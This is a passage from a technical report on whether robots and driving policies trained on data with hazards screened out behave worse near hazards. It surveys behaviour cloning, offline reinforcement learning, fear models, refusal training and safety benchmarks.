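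This is the clearest theoretical support for the second premise, because the right action depends on a fact that the data don't contain. The same thing happened in a simulation of one of the stable problems, where the cloned policy's errors in use grew during training even as its score on held-out demonstrations improved. Random movements did better than any of the learned policies.

But the missing information here is how to make small corrections, and a robot can gather it safely. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain behaviour cloning works well if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the intended path and the expert steers back towards it. The error then grows roughly in proportion to T. Adding small random disturbances to the expert's movements can provide the spread, and driving researchers use synthetic perturbations for a similar purpose. A robot could practise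 this all day with plastic plates. It would learn to steady a knocked plate, but small noise around the plate's path would not add a child's hand to the recordings.

It's also unclear how often real robots encounter the worst cases. Foster and colleagues found no penalty for longer episodes in a simulated walker, even though it has continuous actions. Diffusion policies, which produce a movement by refining random noise, and action chunking, which outputs several movements at once, also helped in the simulation. Many vision-language-action models use one or both of these techniques, and neither falls within the class of simple policies in the proof for stable systems.

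### Critics with no record of bad outcomes

In Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, a critic scores an action by adding its immediate reward to the best score available from the next state. The policy then tends to select actions with high scores.

Suppose the dinner-table robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering a plate, and each step of delay reduces its value by 1 per cent. Carrying the plate close past the child takes 20 steps and going round her takes 40. If the data include no injuries, a critic that fits them accurately scores the short route at about 0.82 and the long one at about 0.67. Now suppose the short route has a 1 per cent chance of an injury that the designers count as −100. Its correct score is then about 1 lower, which puts it below zero. The critic can learn this only from recordings in which injuries or near misses occur and the reward counts them. A reward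 like Fang and colleagues', which ignores near misses, would not be enough.

Untried actions cause a further problem. The critic is trained using the highest score in the next state, even if nobody took that action there. Scores for untried actions are guesses, and taking the maximum favours those that are too high. Suppose five untried actions are all really worth 0.5, but their scores range from 0.3 to 0.8. The critic will score the next state at 0.8 and pass that error back to earlier states. A robot that was still practising would try the overrated action and do worse than predicted, which would lower the score, but a critic that learns only from stored data gets no such correction.

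Conservative Q-learning responds by making the critic pessimistic about actions missing from the data. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, describe the idea and adapt it. During training, the method adds a penalty of the form

τ × ln(Σ exp(Q(s, v)/τ)) − Q(s, a),

where Q is the critic's score, s is a recorded state, a is the action recorded there and the sum runs over a sample of possible actions v. The first term is a smoothed maximum, which comes closer to the true maximum as τ gets smaller. Training reduces the penalty by lowering the scores of untried actions that look better than the recorded one. In the example above, the critic would lose its unsupported preference for the action it had scored at 0.8.

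The resulting policy stays close to what the data cover, which is useful if the dangers lie elsewhere. But the penalty depends on whether an action is familiar, not whether it is safe. If the data contain no emergency stops, the critic will give a low value to stopping as well as to swinging the arm wildly, and the familiar action when a hand reaches in is to keep handling the plate.

Tabbara and Sibai apply the same pessimism to a program that scores how safe each state is. Their training lowers the scores of unfamiliar states, even safe ones, so that the system stays where its scores are reliable. They train it on both safe and unsafe recordings, and a screened robot wouldn't have the unsafe ones. But they also describe a method by Castañeda and colleagues that needs only safe recordings. It samples random actions, finds those that an imitation policy would be unlikely to choose, and labels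 the states they lead to as if they were unsafe.

That would give a screened robot low safety scores near a blade without anyone having to record a blade. But a mug at an odd angle may get a low score too. The approach also works only when the robot's own movement would take it somewhere unfamiliar. When a child walks up to the table, the robot is already in an unfamiliar state, and the score is little help in getting out of it.

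### Forgetting what an accident taught

A robot that has experienced hazards can also lose the benefit of that experience. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied this in deep Q-networks, agents that use a neural network as the critic in Q-learning. Early in training, such an agent has many accidents, so its critic learns low scores for the actions that cause them. Once the agent starts to avoid accidents, its new data stop including any. The system eventually deletes the old recordings, or new ones far outnumber them. Further training then changes the network to suit common states and disturbs its scores for rare ones, until the agent repeats the same accident.

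Accidents can become rare in an agent's training data even if the agent keeps all of it. If an agent has 100 accidents in its first 10,000 episodes and none afterwards, accidents fall from 1 per cent of the data after 10,000 episodes to 0.01 per cent after a million.

To show the cycle, Lipton and colleagues designed a game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill, at a position between 0 and 1, and moves about 0.01 left or right each turn, with some random noise. Higher positions earn more reward, but a player who goes past either end falls and dies. The solution is to move right when below a certain position and left when above it. The agent quickly found a good policy, but with more training it began to move right every time and went over the edge. In Cart-Pole, a standard test in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the agent eventually dropped the pole or lost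 the cart at a steady rate.

Their solution is to train a second network, the fear model, to predict whether an accident will follow within a few steps. After each accident, the system stores the last few states before it in a separate list of dangerous states. It trains the fear model on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, so dangerous states remain half of the training data however rare accidents become. The system then multiplies the fear model's prediction by a constant λ and subtracts the result from the score that the critic learns for any action leading towards danger.

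With this addition, every agent in Adventure Seeker stopped dying within 14 runs. In the Atari game Asteroids, the agents scored more points and died less often. In Freeway, another Atari game, they learned to play, while an ordinary agent scored nothing in the time allowed. In Seaquest, also on Atari, they scored more but died about as often as before, perhaps because the points outweighed the deaths.

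Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying the accidents more often during training, but this did not improve on the ordinary agent. The data had to include states from early enough before each accident. For Adventure Seeker, the last five states before each fall were enough. In Cart-Pole, a similarly short list worked on some runs and failed on others. On the failed runs, the fear model reacted only in the last five moves, when the pole could no longer be saved, so they extended the list to 20 states. A robot's data would therefore need to include the moments when it could still have avoided the harm, as well as the accidents themselves.

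The fear model can also lower a policy's average reward. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the reduction is at most λ times the share of time the best policy spends in dangerous states. They assume this share is tiny, which is reasonable in their games but less so for a robot clearing a table with a child beside it, since the robot may have to work close to danger to do the job at all.

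These experiments are weak evidence about large robot models because they used simple games and, in the two toy problems, networks with a single layer of 128 units. A policy trained once on a fixed dataset doesn't go through the cycle. The agents also learned which states were dangerous only by having accidents, so a robot with no accidents on record would have an empty list of dangerous states. The study is most relevant to robots that learn about hazards from demonstrations or simulation and then keep training for months on screened tasks, because every safe episode dilutes the earlier lessons.

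### When unseen states cause no trouble

The second premise, that a policy acts badly in states missing from its data, is false if taken literally. A robot's camera almost never produces exactly the same image twice, so nearly every state at deployment is missing from the training data. If policies failed in all of these states, no robot with a learned policy would work. Neural networks generalise, so a policy that has practised with twenty cups will probably handle a new one.

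An unseen state causes trouble mainly when the right action there differs from the right action in similar recorded states. A new cup causes little trouble because it needs much the same grip as an old one. Mario pressed against a wall is close to a state that the demonstrator passed through on every jump, but the demonstrations showed nothing useful to do there. Near-hazard states often have the same problem. A few centimetres of blade at the edge of a napkin hardly change the camera image, but they mean the robot should stop instead of carrying on. A smooth policy needs examples of both cases to learn such a sharp change, and a screened dataset only has examples where carrying on is right.

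How badly a policy does in these states also depends on whether the data include recoveries from small deviations and on how much error the situation allows. A robot that works slowly with light objects can make several poor choices and still recover, but one handling a pan of hot oil may not recover from its first.

The best argument that a policy will generalise is that stopping is the right response to many different hazards, so the policy might not need examples of each one. If its data include plenty of stops for chair legs and colleagues' elbows, it could well stop for a child's hand, which would look like another obstacle. Some of AutoRT's recordings may include such stops, though its picking script would not have produced them.

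The knife in the napkin is a harder case, because nothing is in the robot's way. If the policy has lifted hundreds of harmless napkins, it will probably generalise well and lift this one the same way.

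## Do robots trained without hazard data do worse near hazards?

There are theoretical reasons to expect a robot to act badly in unfamiliar states near hazards, but they don't establish how much worse a real robot would do. An experiment could measure this by training the same policy with and without hazard data and counting how often each version causes harm. The closest published test used small mobile robots navigating cluttered rooms.

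### A navigation study with collisions added

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, trained policies to reach a goal without a map, using a laser scanner to measure the distance to nearby obstacles. The demonstrations came from another learned policy, which drove a simulated robot 40 centimetres wide around a cluttered room ten metres square. The researchers stored the episodes that reached the goal separately from those that ended in a collision. Of the dataset's 200,000 samples, each a single step of driving, 90% came from successful episodes and 10% from collision episodes.

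Wang and colleagues then compared four ways of training. One was behaviour cloning on only the successful episodes. The other three used implicit Q-learning, a kind of offline reinforcement learning in which the policy copies recorded actions, giving more weight to those the critic scores highly. The first of these used only the successes, and the second used the successes and collisions together. In the third, which they propose, the collisions train the critic but the policy still copies only successful episodes.

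Collision data can improve a policy even if the policy never copies the collisions. The reward penalises collisions, so training the critic on them lowers its score for actions that lead towards a crash, even in episodes that ended well. The policy copies each action with a weight of e^A, where A is the critic's score for the action minus its score for the state. Suppose a robot passed the same cabinet in two successful episodes, once with 5 centimetres to spare and once with 50. If A is −0.5 for the close pass and 0.5 for the wide one (both numbers are invented), the weights are about 0.61 and 1.65, so the wide pass counts about 2.7 times as much.

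This can teach a robot to keep its distance from hazards, but not how to escape a position where every recorded episode ended in a crash, because the policy has no successful action to copy there.

Wang and colleagues tested the policies on 50 trips in each of three simulated rooms, the training room and two new ones, and ran the whole set three times. The table gives percentages of trips, with the reported spreads.

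| Training | Collisions, all rooms | Collisions, hardest room | Goal reached, all rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, successes only | 13.1 ± 3.7 | 30.7 ± 6.6 | 82.2 |
| Offline reinforcement learning, successes only | 12.3 ± 2.7 | 27.4 ± 2.7 | 83.3 |
| Offline reinforcement learning, collisions mixed in | 14.8 ± 3.0 | 32.4 ± 4.3 | 80.8 |
| Offline reinforcement learning, collisions for the critic only | 10.9 ± 1.6 | 25.3 ± 1.9 | 85.3 |

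The critic-only version had the fewest collisions in every room. It also ran out of time less often than behaviour cloning, so it did not avoid collisions by hesitating. But the drop from 13.1 to 10.9 per cent overstates the effect of the collision data, because the training method changed too. In a fairer comparison, with offline reinforcement learning on successes only, giving the critic collision data lowered the collision rate by 1.4 percentage points overall and 2.1 in the hardest room.

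Even the larger difference could be chance. Behaviour cloning's rate corresponds to 59 collisions in 450 trips, and the critic-only version's to 49. If the trips were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the difference would run from about 2 points in behaviour cloning's favour to 6.5 in the other direction. (The rates for the other two versions don't correspond to whole numbers of collisions in 150 trips per room, so they probably come from a different number of runs.)

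Collisions fell by a similar proportion in every room, between an eighth and a fifth. In the hardest room they fell from 46 to 38 in 150 trips, compared with one fewer in each of the easier rooms, mainly because there were more collisions to prevent. Even the best policy still hit something on a quarter of its trips in the hardest room.

Leaving out collisions is also more like applying a success filter than a task screen. All four policies learned from the same kind of trip in the same cluttered room, and the successful episodes probably included many close passes. The success-only policies therefore had some experience near obstacles, so the study may understate the effect of having none.

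The mixed version, however, did worse than the version with no collisions, so training a robot to copy its accidents may be worse than leaving them out of its training data. The amount of collision data may also matter. Collisions made up 10 per cent of the mixed dataset but only 1.5 per cent of the samples that trained the critic in the proposed method, so the comparison can't show whether the proposed method did better because it separated the collision data or because it used less of it.

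Wang and colleagues also ran the policies on a real wheeled robot in three indoor settings and on a four-legged one in a fourth. The critic-only version reached its goals without a collision, while the others hit things or got stuck. The researchers don't report how many trials they ran, so these runs are better treated as demonstrations than measurements. In one, the legged robot avoided a pedestrian who appeared suddenly, although its policy had trained only in simulation. A person's legs look much like any other obstacle to a laser scanner, which may be why avoidance carried over. The researchers report no matching result for the success-only policies, so this run doesn't show whether the collision data helped.

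### Unfamiliar conditions and failed tasks

Much of the evidence for robot arms comes from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Current vision-language-action models succeed at nearly all of these tasks after training on the standard demonstrations. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests which changes make the models fail by varying the conditions one at a time.

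The most relevant change was to the arm's starting position. The task, objects and instruction stayed the same, but the arm's joints started at different angles than in the demonstrations. The success rate fell from 97.1 to 37.2 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT, an openly available model, and from 94.2 to 6.6 per cent for π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. With new textures on the table and walls, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 92.4 per cent of the time. Both changes produce states missing from the data, but only the new starting position requires different movements.

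Fei and colleagues then trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional successful recordings from varied conditions. Its success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent with moved cameras, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent with changed starting positions. Adding more varied successful recordings evidently doesn't fix every gap in coverage.

Newer models are less fragile. *RoboSeed* (2026), an evaluation of several robot models, reports that one of them, ABot-M0, scores 80.0 per cent on the LIBERO-Plus variants without training on them, compared with 96.75 per cent on the ordinary tasks. But an overall score can hide a weakness. *DIVA* (2026), a study of how these models handle visual distractions, reports that 1,550 of the 10,030 variants change the robot's starting position. A model could fail all of those and still score nearly 85 per cent.

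Hardware changes also make models fail more often. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models with changes to conditions such as the camera mounting, the table height and how strongly the arm responds to commands. Average success fell from 93.2 per cent to 76.7 at medium severity and 50.9 at the highest. Training on altered images did not help with faults that left the images unchanged. This fits the earlier point about categories of hazard, since one kind of variety in training did not substitute for another.

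All these benchmarks count failed tasks and don't measure harm. Their results support the claim that policies often fail in unfamiliar states, but don't show whether anyone would get hurt. Kim and colleagues accept robustness results as evidence about safety only when the results are tied to avoiding or reducing hazards, and these results aren't.

### When failure is harmful

Policies trained on ordinary data do some harm even in familiar conditions. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) monitored simulated robots for safety violations such as using contact forces above 200 newtons, pushing a neighbouring object by more than 5 millimetres or tilting a carried object by more than 15 degrees. Fifteen policies that completed over 90 per cent of their tabletop tasks still committed at least one violation in 18 to 28 per cent of episodes. In a set of kitchen tasks, 38 to 56 per cent of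 successful attempts included at least one violation.

Those figures count a 5-millimetre nudge to a salt shaker as a violation, which is far less serious than a cut hand, and the scenes contained no people. The main comparison included no policies trained on hazards, so it can't show that missing hazard data caused the violations. More capable policies weren't reliably safer. The recent GR00T-N1.7 broke the rules more often than the older OpenVLA-7B, even though it completed 24.8 percentage points more of its tasks. In a smaller experiment, further training with the benchmark's safety labels raised the share of safe episodes from 85.0 to 90.8 per cent for π0.5, a successor to π0. Training that distinguished safe attempts from unsafe ones could therefore prevent at least some of the violations.

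Putting obstacles in the robot's way is a more direct test. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *VLSA* that the arm rarely collides with objects in ordinary LIBERO tasks, so demonstrations of those tasks probably teach little about avoiding collisions. They took 16 of the tasks, placed everyday objects beside the target or across the arm's path, and ran 1,600 episodes. They report that adding a runtime safety filter raised the rate of collision-free episodes by over 50 per cent. Whether that means a relative gain or percentage points, the unfiltered policy must have hit something in at least a third of episodes.

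*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained policies in scenes that contained obstacles and simulated hands holding objects. A motion planner generated the demonstrations, and people screened out the unsuitable ones, leaving 19,664 collision-free recordings. After training on these, π0.5 collided in 2.7 per cent of episodes with familiar tabletop obstacles and in 10.0 per cent of episodes with unfamiliar objects held in unfamiliar hand poses.

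Hu and colleagues also used π0.5, but their scenes and collision-counting rules differed, so the gap between a third and a tenth is only suggestive. Still, the LIBERO-Safety results make it doubtful that a robot needs accidents in its data to learn to avoid them. When the obstacles were removed, π0.5 took a direct path to the target, which suggests that it had learned to respond to obstacles rather than repeat memorised detours. Its demonstrations showed no harm, but they did show hazards and how to move around them. AutoRT's screen and cleared rooms remove both the harm and the hazards.

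The same experiment measured failures and collisions separately. With unfamiliar hands and objects, π0.5 failed in 48.7 per cent of episodes but collided in only 10.0 per cent, so about four failures in five involved no collision. In many of the failed attempts, the robot stopped too cautiously, wavered until time ran out or picked up the wrong object. Training on ten times as many demonstrations per task reduced collisions only from 12.7 to 10.0 per cent.

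*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) added hazards such as hot cookware and fragile objects to simulated tasks, 66 scenarios in all, and found that weaker models failed more dangerously than stronger ones. The policies in LIBERO-Safety may have failed more gently because they had copied thousands of detours, but this is a guess, since the two benchmarks differ in many other ways.

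A navigation benchmark gives another reason not to rely on a policy to avoid hazards on its own. Pham (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, studied agents that follow spoken-style directions through simulated buildings. Depth measurements and recent movements predicted imminent collisions better than signals from the policy did. The actions close to the policy's preferred one rarely included a safe alternative.

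### Refusals and dangerous instructions

The largest effect of adding hazard data comes from Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*. They built pairs of tasks that need nearly the same movements but differ in whether the result is dangerous, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop. When they trained four vision-language-action models on only the safe tasks, the models completed more of the dangerous versions as they got better at the safe ones.

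On a real arm, π0 completed 46.0 per cent of the safe tasks and 39.6 per cent of the dangerous ones. Chen and colleagues then added an equal number of generated recordings in which the robot receives a dangerous instruction, moves towards the workspace and returns to a safe position. Dangerous completions fell to 0.4 per cent, while safe completions stayed about the same at 47.4 per cent. When the task was to hand something dangerous to a baby, represented by a soft mannequin, completions fell from 82 per cent to zero. Each condition had 100 trials, so that difference is too large to be due to chance.

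This is good evidence that safe demonstrations alone don't teach a robot when to hold back. But every test began with a dangerous instruction, which a task screen could also reject in deployment. No test had a person walk into the workspace halfway through a harmless task. The refusal recordings also came from the same scenario generator as the tests, so the near-perfect result may not carry over to other hazards.

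Refusal training worked slightly less well in simulation, where most of the remaining failures involved pairs that looked or sounded alike. The knife in the napkin would be hard for the same reason.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published the test that would settle this question for robots that propose their own tasks. Such a test would train the same policy on the same number of episodes with and without a task screen, then start both versions from near-hazard states that neither had trained on. In the existing studies, Wang and colleagues varied the hazard data but kept the tasks the same, Chen and colleagues tested dangerous requests, and Fei and colleagues tested unfamiliar starts without measuring harm. Together, their results make it plausible that gaps in training coverage lead to bad actions. None of these teams varied a task screen, so their results don't show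 how much of the problem a screen would cause.

The robots would have to practice in simulation, since the unscreened ones would attempt dangerous tasks around people. Whenever the screen rejected a task, the robot should attempt another, so that both datasets are the same size. Otherwise the screened policy might do worse just because it had less practice.

Researchers would also need to count the near-hazard states in each dataset. If the counts were similar, the screen would have removed little, and any difference between the policies would need another explanation. Counting is fairly easy in a simulator, which records the exact position of every hand and blade, but real recordings would be harder to label automatically. In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) asked three vision-language models to classify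 how safe a scene was or warn of an imminent collision. On a measure that averages performance across the categories, the best score on either task was 56 per cent, while a human expert reached 74.

The test states might include a blade sticking out of a lifted napkin or a hand entering the path of a moving plate. A planner with full knowledge of the scene should first confirm that the robot can still prevent harm from each state. Each state should also have a harmless version, such as the same napkin without the knife, to detect a policy that avoids harm by freezing everywhere. Lyu and colleagues' measures would suit the scoring because they separate safe and unsafe successes and failures and count the time a robot spends too close to a hazard.

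The result could depend on how the policies learn. Wang and colleagues' mixed version suggests that a policy trained to copy every unscreened attempt might become more dangerous, which would make screening look beneficial. A fair test would also include a version whose critic learns from the dangerous episodes and whose reward penalises harm.

A third set of robots would be useful, one that keeps the task screen but practises in simulated rooms with knives lying about and people walking through. If these robots did as well as the unscreened ones, designers could keep rejecting dangerous tasks but leave the knives and people in the rooms. The LIBERO-Safety results give some reason to expect that they would, since π0.5 learned to avoid hands from training data that contained no collisions with them.

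The test would also need to be much larger than the navigation study. It would need about 3,400 independent runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in harm from 13.1 to 10.9 per cent. Wang and colleagues' study used 450 for behaviour cloning. The researchers would have to train each version several times, because two policies trained on the same data can behave differently. This would take a lot of computing, but it is not unrealistic, since LIBERO-Plus already has 10,030 test variants.

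## Does missing near-crash data in driving support the same conclusion?

Driving researchers have trained policies on logs with almost no near-crashes, tested those policies in dangerous simulated situations, and measured how much adding artificial dangerous situations to the training data helps. A similar experiment has yet to be done for robots that propose their own tasks. However, near-crashes are scarce in driving logs because competent drivers seldom have them, whereas the screen on a robot's proposed tasks rejects dangerous situations on purpose.

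### Why driving logs contain so little danger

*Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, an analysis of reports filed between 2014 and 2017, puts the average distance between crashes for conventional cars at about 500,000 miles. At that rate, 100,000 miles of driving would contain 0.2 crashes on average.

Unusual situations are more common than crashes but still rare. Waymo, the robotaxi company, searched its logs for them to build a public dataset, described in *WOD-E2E* (2025). An automatic search flagged 6,888 miles, or 0.1 per cent of the total. Human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of what it found, leaving 0.03 per cent of the total. The largest groups involved intersections, debris on the road and pedestrians. Such scenes are not always dangerous, so near-crashes are presumably rarer still.

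Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that this scarcity is the main obstacle to making self-driving cars safe. They use "curse of rarity" to mean that safety-critical events are so infrequent that most of the data carry very little information about them. In data for a self-driving car's perception system, ordinary examples often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while the usual techniques for unbalanced data can handle ratios only below about a thousand to one. The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because there are fewer dangerous events to learn from.

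A result about how neural networks train supports this. At each step, the training program averages the parameter changes computed from a batch of examples. Suppose a share ρ of the examples is safety-critical, and the changes from ordinary examples average to zero, so they add only noise. If the changes are also about equally large for both kinds of example, the variance of the average is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the program counted every ordinary example as zero. With ρ at one in a million, training would need about a million times as many examples to get an equally reliable average.

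These are strong assumptions, and Liu and Feng say that training does not have to meet them exactly. Ordinary driving also teaches a policy a good deal about lanes and traffic lights. The obvious remedy, concentrating on the critical examples, works only if the data contains some. If a task screen has removed every blade from a robot's data, ρ is zero for blades and there are no blade examples to concentrate on.

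Training on crashes alone would not be enough either. Liu and Feng (2022), in a preprint of the same article, say the critical examples should include near-misses in which the car avoided a crash, because training needs rewards for good actions as well as penalties for bad ones.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, take this further and argue that traffic safety research should learn mainly from crashes that almost happened. Their subject is predicting crashes rather than training cars to drive, but the statistical problem is similar. They point to SHRP2, a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. It captured thousands of near-crashes but far fewer crashes. (Li and colleagues give the number of crashes as hundreds in one place and as 1,000 to 2,000, mostly minor, in another.)

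Counting more events reduces the random error in an estimated rate. If a hypothetical stretch of road had 4 crashes and 400 near-crashes in a year, the error would be about 50 per cent (1/√4) for the crash rate and about 5 per cent (1/√400) for the near-crash rate. The near-crash rate is useful for predicting crashes only if near-crashes turn into crashes at a fairly stable rate.

Li and colleagues doubt that last step. A common measure of a near-crash is time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. A car 15 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. Many situations below 1.5 seconds end safely, and researchers don't agree on a threshold for danger. Near-miss measures are therefore better for ranking situations than for estimating how likely a crash is.

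### ChauffeurNet

In *ChauffeurNet*, an early example of the problem, Waymo researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a policy to copy human drivers from about 26 million examples, equal to 60 days of continuous driving. None of the examples included a real collision. The policy's input was a simple drawing of the scene from above, with other road users as boxes, rather than camera images. A separate perception system produced this drawing from the sensor readings, and the policy used it to predict the car's path over the next two seconds.

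A model trained only by imitation handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lanes well, but it could get stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street or hit the car. Bansal and colleagues attribute this partly to compounding error.

The researchers responded by creating synthetic examples of bad driving from recorded paths. They moved a path's midpoint by up to 0.5 metres in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees at that point, and fitted a smooth curve through it to the original endpoint. They discarded curves too tight to drive but kept those that hit another vehicle or left the road. They gave the synthetic examples a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the policy wouldn't learn to swerve for no reason.

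They also added penalties to the training objective. The most relevant is the collision loss. It takes the predicted chance that the car will cover each square of the drawing, sets it to zero if no other object is there, and averages the results over all squares. A predicted path through a parked car gets a high penalty even if it resembles what a human driver did a moment earlier.

The collision penalty works only with the perturbed data. A policy trained on real logs soon predicts paths close to the recorded ones, which never hit anything, so the collision loss falls to almost zero and the policy stops learning from it. The artificial collisions in the perturbed data keep the loss high enough for the policy to continue learning.

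But the imitation objective still rewards the policy for copying those artificial collisions. To counter this, Bansal and colleagues tried either halving the weight of imitation throughout training or switching imitation off in a random half of the examples, leaving only the penalties and some related objectives. They tested five versions of the policy in simulation, with 20 scenarios in each test.

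| Training | Hit the parked car | Recovered from a displaced start |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | About half | None |
| With perturbed paths | About half | At least half |
| With perturbed paths and penalties | About half | At least half |
| As above, imitation at half weight | About half | All |
| As above, imitation off for half the examples | 10% | All |

In the displaced-start test, the car approached a bend away from the centre of its lane and pointing the wrong way. Training on perturbed paths was enough to teach it to recover at lower speeds. In the parked-car test, perturbed paths made little difference until the training also penalised collisions and sometimes stopped rewarding imitation.

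The best version's 10 per cent collision rate is a rough figure because it comes from two collisions in 20. Some scenarios also began so fast that there was no time to steer round the car. In a third test, with a slow vehicle ahead, the same version did slightly worse than the version with imitation at half weight. It tried to overtake in the two most extreme cases and clipped the edge of the road.

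Bansal and colleagues also compared the policies' predictions with recorded human driving on 10,000 ordinary examples. The imitation-only policy made smaller errors than the best version but drove much worse in the simulator. A robot developer who checks policies only against held-out demonstrations could likewise choose the worse one.

### Adding reinforcement learning to imitation

A second Waymo study, *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu et al., 2022), tested the effect of difficult data more directly. It used over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. To find the difficult scenes, the researchers trained a classifier on 5,600 scenes that people had labelled dangerous and 80,000 labelled safe. The classifier predicted whether one of Waymo's existing driving programs would have a collision or near-miss if it drove the scene again in simulation. The researchers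 then trained policies on all the scenes, on the hardest tenth or on the hardest hundredth.

The study compared four methods: plain behaviour cloning, MGAIL, reinforcement learning alone, and the proposed method, which combines reinforcement learning with behaviour cloning. Like behaviour cloning, MGAIL imitates people, but it also practises in a simulator, so its driving has to stay human-like after its own mistakes.

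The reward for the last two is zero while the car keeps at least a metre from other vehicles and the edge of the road, and becomes steadily more negative as either distance shrinks. Passing another car with 30 centimetres to spare gives a reward of −0.7, so the policy learns from near-misses as well as collisions. When Lu and colleagues penalised only collisions and leaving the road, the policy collided and left the road more often.

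The table gives the percentage of the hardest 1 per cent of test scenes in which the car hit something or left the road.

| Method | Trained on all scenes | Trained on the hardest tenth | Trained on the hardest hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 9.7 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| Imitation in a simulator (MGAIL) | 7.3 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 5.3 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Behaviour cloning with reinforcement learning | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

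Concentrating training on difficult scenes helped behaviour cloning a good deal, but only up to a point. Behaviour cloning did worse when trained on the hardest 1 per cent of scenes (40,000) than on the hardest 10 per cent (400,000). On the full test set, which is mostly ordinary driving, the policy trained on the hardest 1 per cent failed in 6.9 per cent of scenes, compared with 4.4 per cent for one trained on all scenes. So ordinary scenes do contribute, contrary to the simplifying assumption in Liu and Feng's result.

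The combined method did not outperform MGAIL on the full test set when both trained on the hardest tenth. It failed in 2.8 per cent of scenes and MGAIL in 2.5 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. The combined policy also covered only 88 per cent of the distance that the human drivers did, compared with 98 per cent for behaviour cloning, so part of its safety may have come from driving more slowly. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without making the policy much less safe.

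A weakness in the simulator probably counted against the combined method. Other road users replayed their recorded movements whatever the policy did, so a car behind would hit the policy's car if it braked where the human driver hadn't. In a sample of failures that Lu and colleagues sorted by type, these collisions made up 15 of 40 for the combined method and 6 of 40 for MGAIL. The replay also meant that the policies never practised with drivers who reacted to them.

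### Data and training signal

Both studies suggest that hazard data help much more when the training objective distinguishes good behaviour from bad. In *ChauffeurNet*, adding artificial collisions to plain imitation did not improve how the model handled the parked car. In Lu and colleagues' study, training on only the hardest tenth of scenes instead of all of them cut behaviour cloning's failure rate on the hardest scenes from 9.7 to 5.8 per cent. Training on all the scenes and adding reinforcement learning cut it to 3.7 per cent.

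The reward did this with the help of new data. Reinforcement learning lets the policy drive in the simulator, where it enters states that no human driver recorded, including collisions. MGAIL also drives in the simulator but has no safety reward, so its results give some indication of the effect of practice alone. With all scenes, practice lowered the failure rate from 9.7 to 7.3 per cent, and the combined method, with its safety reward, reached 3.7. The methods differ in other ways, so this division between practice and reward is only approximate.

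For self-proposing robots, weakening the task screen would therefore do little good if they still trained by copying whatever had completed the task.

### How developers fill the gap now

Recent studies mostly generate the missing near-crash events instead of waiting for them to happen. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Stuttgart and Mercedes-Benz, gives the most informative comparison. The researchers first tested SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, two published policies that plan a path from camera images, in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that renders realistic collision courses from recorded scenes.

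Better perception would not have prevented most of the policies' crashes, because they had usually detected the other vehicle. DiffusionDrive had detected it in 95.9 per cent of its collisions, and SparseDrive in 95.8 per cent. DiffusionDrive hit stationary vehicles in about 7 per cent of episodes and vehicles coming from the side in half, even though it detected the side-approaching vehicles more reliably.

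Seyam and colleagues then generated dangerous scenes tailored to each policy. They copied the policy's path planner and fed it vehicle positions directly, which avoided rendering video at every step. An optimisation program adjusted another car's steering and acceleration until it threatened a collision on the path the policy would take. A second program calculated an escape path for each scene. The researchers discarded the 15 per cent of scenes in which no escape path cleared the other car by 4 metres after a one-second reaction delay. The remaining scenes were near-hazard states, each paired with an example of the right response.

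They rendered 50 such scenes as video for each policy and mixed them with ordinary driving. For comparison, they trained on 50 scenes of several other kinds. The table shows the percentage collision rates in NeuroNCAP. Results with extra training are averages over three training runs.

| Extra training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0 | 37.5 |
| Recovery from small deviations, no threat | 23.8 | 34.7 |
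| Close passes, with a path that doesn't react | 19.1 | 38.8 |
| Scripted threats, with an escape | 17.9 | 34.3 |
| Threats designed against the other policy | 15.7 | 30.8 |
| Threats designed against this policy | 12.2 | 19.2 |

Normal driving performance barely declined. The results support the earlier suspicion that practice at recovering from small errors teaches a policy little about hazards. They also show that the recorded response matters, because DiffusionDrive learned nothing useful from the close passes, where another vehicle came near the car but the path to copy did not account for it.

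The difference between the last two rows suggests that a single hazard dataset may not suit every robot. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell by 18.3 percentage points when it trained on scenes aimed at its own weaknesses, but by only 6.7 points with scenes aimed at SparseDrive's. However, SparseDrive kept most of its improvement when it trained on DiffusionDrive's scenes. With only two policies and one simulator, it is hard to know which result is typical. The generated scenes also included no pedestrians or cyclists.

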